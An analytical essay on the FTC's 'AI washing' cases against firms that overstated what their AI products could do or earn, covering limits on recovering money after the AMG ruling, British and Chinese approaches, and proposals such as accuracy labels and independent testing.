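In May 2026, DLA Piper counted the case against Cox Media Group and its suppliers as the FTC's thirteenth AI washing case since 2024. Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) gave the same total on August 27. The September 15 and October 13, 2026 issues of the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* list no newer AI washing case among the federal actions they cover, so the total was probably still thirteen in early autumn.

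The law firm Benesch sorts the FTC's early cases into claims about earnings, claims about what the AI can do, and tools that help customers deceive others. DLA Piper did not list its thirteen cases, but thirteen that seem to fit its description divide as follows.

| Main allegation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Buyers would earn money with the help of AI | FBA Machine, Ascend Ecom, Empire Holdings, Growth Cave, Click Profit, Air AI |
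| The product could do something it could not, or the firm had no evidence that it could | DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Workado, CMG and its suppliers |
| The tool helped customers deceive others | Rytr, whose order the FTC later cancelled |

The boundaries are debatable. For example, one could add NGL Labs, the messaging app company that the FTC accused in July 2024 of falsely claiming that AI filtered out bullying.

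Nearly half of these cases have little to do with accuracy. FBA Machine promised buyers an income from online shops run with "AI-powered software", but sellers made much the same promise about vending machines long before AI was available. Growth Cave is closer to an ordinary capability case, because it said its software would automate nearly 100% of the work of setting up and running an online course. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the FTC alleged that users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages to customers themselves. Air AI made both kinds of claim, since it also told buyers that its conversational AI could work autonomously and replace employees (DLA Piper, 2025).

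Seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count involve claims made to businesses. The firm probably included people who only hoped to start a business, since it is hard to reach seven without them. A school district buying weapons scanners has lawyers and a procurement office, while someone who buys a kit to start an online shop may have neither. The figure therefore doesn't show that the FTC has turned to protecting sophisticated buyers.

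Fleischaker (2026) argues in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that scrutiny has, if anything, intensified since the FTC announced a group of AI cases in September 2024. That may be true if scrutiny by the advertising industry's self-regulators is included, but the FTC's own filings have slowed. It filed ten of the cases in the table between June 2024 and March 2025. In February 2026, DLA Piper counted only three new ones since April 2025.

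### Why no large model developer is on the list

None of the defendants in the table trains the large general-purpose models that many AI products now run on. Most are small, though some, such as CMG and the publicly listed Evolv, are substantial businesses. In 2023 the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI that covered false statements ChatGPT had made about real people, but it does not appear to have led to a case.

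Other bodies have challenged large companies, which do make claims worth investigating. The advertising industry's self-regulator questioned claims by Apple, Google and Microsoft, Italy obtained commitments from DeepSeek and Mistral AI, and Apple's customers won a $250 million settlement.

Current federal policy may be part of the reason for the FTC's choice of targets, but it can't be all of it. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that firms that develop AI "may be less of a focus" under the current administration. However, the FTC brought eight of the thirteen cases before this administration took office, and none of those was against a large model developer either.

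Large developers are also harder to catch in a plain falsehood, because their lawyers review advertisements and much of what they publish is either vague praise or a benchmark score that may well be accurate for one setup. Air AI's promise of a refund is much easier to disprove. Competitors can challenge some of the remaining claims themselves. Troutman explains that under the Lanham Act, a competitor that proves an AI claim literally false does not need a survey to show that it deceived consumers, and can ask a court to halt the campaign before trial.

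The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy would apply to the large developers, but mainly for hidden steering. Keith Fentonmiller complains in Techdirt that the proposal does not identify "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, want the agency to withdraw it and return to protecting consumers. If the FTC wants to examine the large developers, starting with their performance claims would be less contentious.

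### Limits on recovering money

For about forty years, the FTC got most of its refunds through section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for a "permanent injunction". In one such case, a court ordered Scott Tucker, who ran payday lending companies, to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The justices reasoned that an injunction governs future conduct and does not return money already taken. They also doubted that Congress would have let the agency bypass its own administrative process without saying so, especially since section 19 of the Act allows refunds only under certain conditions.

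The FTC now has two main ways to win refunds from an unwilling company. It can obtain a final administrative order and then sue under section 19, or it can sue under that section directly if the company broke one of certain specific rules. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* in the FBA Machine case relies on the Business Opportunity Rule, which governs the sale of ready-made businesses. The agency accused Air AI of breaking that rule and another on telephone sales.

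No comparable rule covers accuracy claims for AI. A reseller that misleadingly tells hospitals its transcription tool is 96% accurate on wards would usually break only Section 5, so the FTC would have to take the slower route. The agency therefore has a financial reason to pursue get-rich schemes over inflated accuracy figures. It can still obtain money if the company agrees to pay, as accessiBe did in a $1 million settlement over claims that its AI made websites accessible to people with disabilities, but Workado paid nothing.

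Even where the FTC can win a judgment, the amount it collects is often much smaller.

| Defendant | Judgment | What the defendant must hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Air AI and its operators | $18 million | $50,000 |
| FBA Machine and its owner | $15.8 million | Frozen funds at six financial companies, and any proceeds of a Florida property after debts and costs |
| Growth Cave's operations manager | $48.6 million | $35,000 |
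| Growth Cave's two chief executives | $48.6 million | A multimillion-dollar house, investment and bank accounts, a Rolls-Royce, a Ferrari and other assets |

Each of the FTC's Growth Cave orders includes the same $48.6 million judgment. The FTC alleges total customer losses of nearly $50 million, so the judgments should not be added together. A related company that profited from the scheme must pay another $43,000.

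Air AI's customers lost about $19 million, according to the complaint as reported by CFO Dive. The $50,000 is roughly 26 cents for every $100 lost. The FTC agreed to suspend most of the judgment because the company and its operators could not pay it. The money has often gone by the time an agency wins. In this case, the FTC sued in August 2025 over deception that it alleged had begun in February 2023.

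The suspended part of a judgment still has some use. If FBA Machine's owner, Bratislav Rozenfeld, hid a significant asset from the FTC, he must pay the full $15.8 million, less what he has already paid. The order also makes the debt hard to escape through bankruptcy. But reports of the case should give both the judgment and the amount collected.

Several senators introduced a bill in April 2026 to restore the FTC's power to get refunds under section 13(b). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell-Led Bill Would Restore FTC Authority to Return Billions to Consumers* says that the agency returned $11.2 billion in the five years before the *AMG* decision and $2 billion in the five years after. That comparison probably exaggerates the decision's effect, because the earlier total appears to include more than $9.5 billion that Volkswagen repaid to buyers of its falsely advertised "clean diesel"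 cars. Without that case, the two periods look similar.

There is little public disagreement about the principle. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the FTC accepts that the Court read the law correctly and says that "Congress can fix that problem". Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, agreed at a Senate hearing that Congress should act quickly. But an earlier bill, which the House passed after the 2021 decision according to the Office of Rep. Schakowsky, never became law.

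### Deterrence and innovation

Refunds alone can't deter a seller that expects to escape notice. Suppose a false accuracy figure brings in $1 million of profit and the seller has a one in ten chance of being caught. If the seller would only have to return the money, the expected cost is $100,000 and the lie is still profitable. A penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make it unprofitable. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, so restoring section 13(b) would do more to help cheated buyers than to deter dishonest sellers.

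Bans may achieve more. The FTC permanently barred Rozenfeld from selling business opportunities or helping others sell them, including by writing advertisements and sales scripts, so he can't simply market them for another firm. The order also requires him to have written evidence for any claim about earnings and to show it to customers who ask, which Workado doesn't have to do for its buyers.

The FTC's leadership argues that suing dishonest sellers helps the industry. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs its consumer protection bureau, said in September 2025 that people will not adopt AI broadly unless they trust the marketplace. That December, Ferguson said AI companies' claims were "not infrequently" "wildly inaccurate". But both also worry about extending liability too far. When the FTC set aside the Rytr order, it quoted Ferguson's warning that treating a tool as illegal because someone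 might misuse it could strangle a revolutionary technology "in its cradle".

The worry that liability will discourage innovation is reasonable when a developer is liable for what strangers do with its model, because it may respond by withdrawing a useful product. The worry is much weaker for false claims, because a company accused of inflating an accuracy figure can correct the figure and keep selling the product. Liability for false claims could still discourage some true ones. A small firm that can't afford a proper test may say nothing about accuracy, depriving buyers of a figure that might have been true.

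Critics object less to this distinction than to how the agency applies it. Consumer groups thought Rytr's product fell on the prohibited side. Democratic senators also question the FTC's independence, because President Trump fired its Democratic members. Lima-Strong (2026) reported in April that only two of the five seats were filled, both by Republicans. The vacancies matter for AI policy because the reasoning behind the Rytr reversal began as a dissent Ferguson wrote while in the minority, and no minority commissioner is left to write one now.

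### Britain's fines and China's list of words

Since April 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies without first going to court, which the FTC cannot do. It can also order them to compensate customers, and companies can appeal to a court afterwards. Even for a first offence, the maximum fine is 10% of turnover, or £500,000 for a reseller with a turnover of £5 million. The authority's first eight investigations under these powers, announced in November 2025, concerned online prices and sales tactics, so they don't show how it would handle a claim about AI.

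The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the British advertising industry's self-regulator, handles many individual complaints. It applies the same evidence rules to claims about AI as to other claims, and these rules resemble the FTC's. It can rule that an unsupported advertisement must not appear again. The advertising code makes the marketer primarily responsible, but agencies and publishers must also follow it. The ASA cannot fine anyone, but it can refer persistent offenders to trading standards officers, who enforce consumer law. A ruling can stop an advertisement quickly, but the seller keeps the money it has already made from it.

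China restricted both the words marketers use for driver-assistance systems and the upgrades developers make to them. On March 29, 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on a motorway, seconds after its driver had taken over from the driver-assistance system. In April, the industry ministry told nearly 60 representatives of the car industry not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to a transcript of the meeting that Reuters saw. The ministry also said that carmakers would need approval before sending software upgrades for these systems to cars already on the road.

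California's case against Tesla took more than three years to reach a decision, whereas the Chinese ministry acted within three weeks of the crash. But the carmakers had no public hearing to argue that a term was accurate, and banning a word also prevents truthful uses of it. The Chinese approach was faster partly because it lacked safeguards that American courts would require.

### What five proposals would change

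The main proposals differ in how much they would ask of developers and marketers.

| Proposal | Change for developers | Change for marketers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before a claim | Submit each version to an outside tester | Wait for the result before publishing |
| Standard accuracy labels | Run a prescribed test and report the result | Show the label unaltered |
| Restricted names | Choose product names that fit a legal definition | Drop certain words from advertisements |
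| A duty to correct resellers | Watch what resellers claim and act on false claims | Accept checks by the supplier |
| Existing law alone | None | None |

Independent testing already works for facial recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that developers submit voluntarily and publishes the results. IntelliVision advertised that its software was among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. When the FTC challenged those claims in December 2024, it could point to NIST tests in which the company's software was not among the top 100. In the Workado case, by contrast, the most relevant results came from two students who happened to have posted them online.

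Making such tests compulsory would be expensive for small firms. If a test on hospital wards costs $10,000 and a transcription tool needs retesting after each monthly update, its builder would spend $120,000 a year. A large developer could easily afford this, but a start-up with three hospital customers might have to stop updating its product or stop mentioning accuracy. American courts might also object to a rule that bans a truthful claim until someone approves it. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), an appeals court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not reject health claims for dietary supplements without considering whether a disclaimer would be enough. Compulsory testing makes most sense where a wrong output can injure someone, but it would not stop a reseller from using a valid result from one task to promote the tool for another.

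A standard label would deal with that problem more directly. New cars in the United States carry a fuel economy figure. Carmakers mostly measure it themselves using a government procedure, and the Environmental Protection Agency checks a sample. In 2012 the agency found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the figures for about 900,000 cars, and in 2014 the companies agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty. The agency could prove the error because all carmakers had to use the same test.

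A label for medical transcription might show the share of words transcribed correctly in quiet dictation and on a busy ward, with errors in drug doses listed separately. The reseller would then have to show the 81%. Developers could still game the test, for example by training on its recordings, so the organisers would have to keep the recordings secret and replace them regularly. Labels also need a defined task, so they would suit transcription, text detection and weapons scanning, but not a general chatbot that one customer uses for poems and another for tax advice.

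Restricting product names is the cheapest proposal for companies to comply with. California's SB 1398, in force since January 2023, forbids carmakers and dealers from naming or describing a driver-assistance feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the car can drive itself. They must also give buyers a notice describing what the feature can and cannot do, including when a software update adds it later. The notice adds more than the ban on misleading names because it reaches every buyer. The ban adds little to general deception law, which applies a similar test, and the DMV's case against Tesla began under older rules before SB 1398 existed.

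Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by letting ministers reserve certain words for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving and making it an offence to use those words to market other vehicles to consumers. The government consulted in 2025 on which words to reserve. A fixed list saves a regulator from proving what each name implies, but a marketer can look for a suggestive word that is not on it. The approach also depends on an agreed boundary between cars that need a driver's attention and cars that do not. No such boundary exists for "intelligent" or "expert-level", so lawmakers would struggle to reserve those words for products that deserve them.

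A duty to correct resellers would place the largest new burden on developers. An honest developer now faces little risk if it has no reason to suspect a reseller, which gives it an incentive not to check what resellers claim. The FTC already tells advertisers to train their paid endorsers and monitor what they say. A similar duty could require developers to give resellers the test conditions, check a sample of their advertisements, and stop supplying any reseller that refuses to correct a false claim.

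The duty would have to stop at firms that have a contract with the developer. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't know who is selling it or under what name. A developer with 500 resellers could not listen to every sales call, but it could easily search their websites for its own accuracy figures. The reseller should remain responsible too, because otherwise it could treat the developer's silence as approval.

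The argument for relying on existing law alone is that it already forbids nearly everything these proposals target. Section 5 of the FTC Act covers false figures, misleading names and staged demonstrations, and it applied to AI products without Congress having to define AI. New definitions could also become outdated quickly. A 2023 statute based on hallucination rates would have had to choose one of several ways to calculate them, and companies still use different ones.

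But under existing law, the FTC acts after the sale, often recovers little, and usually cannot fine a first offender. Restoring its power to obtain refunds and allowing modest penalties for first offences would address much of this without changing what any honest seller may say. A ward manager would still not know a tool's error rate before buying it, so a label or a published test would still be needed in the few uses where a wrong word can injure a patient.
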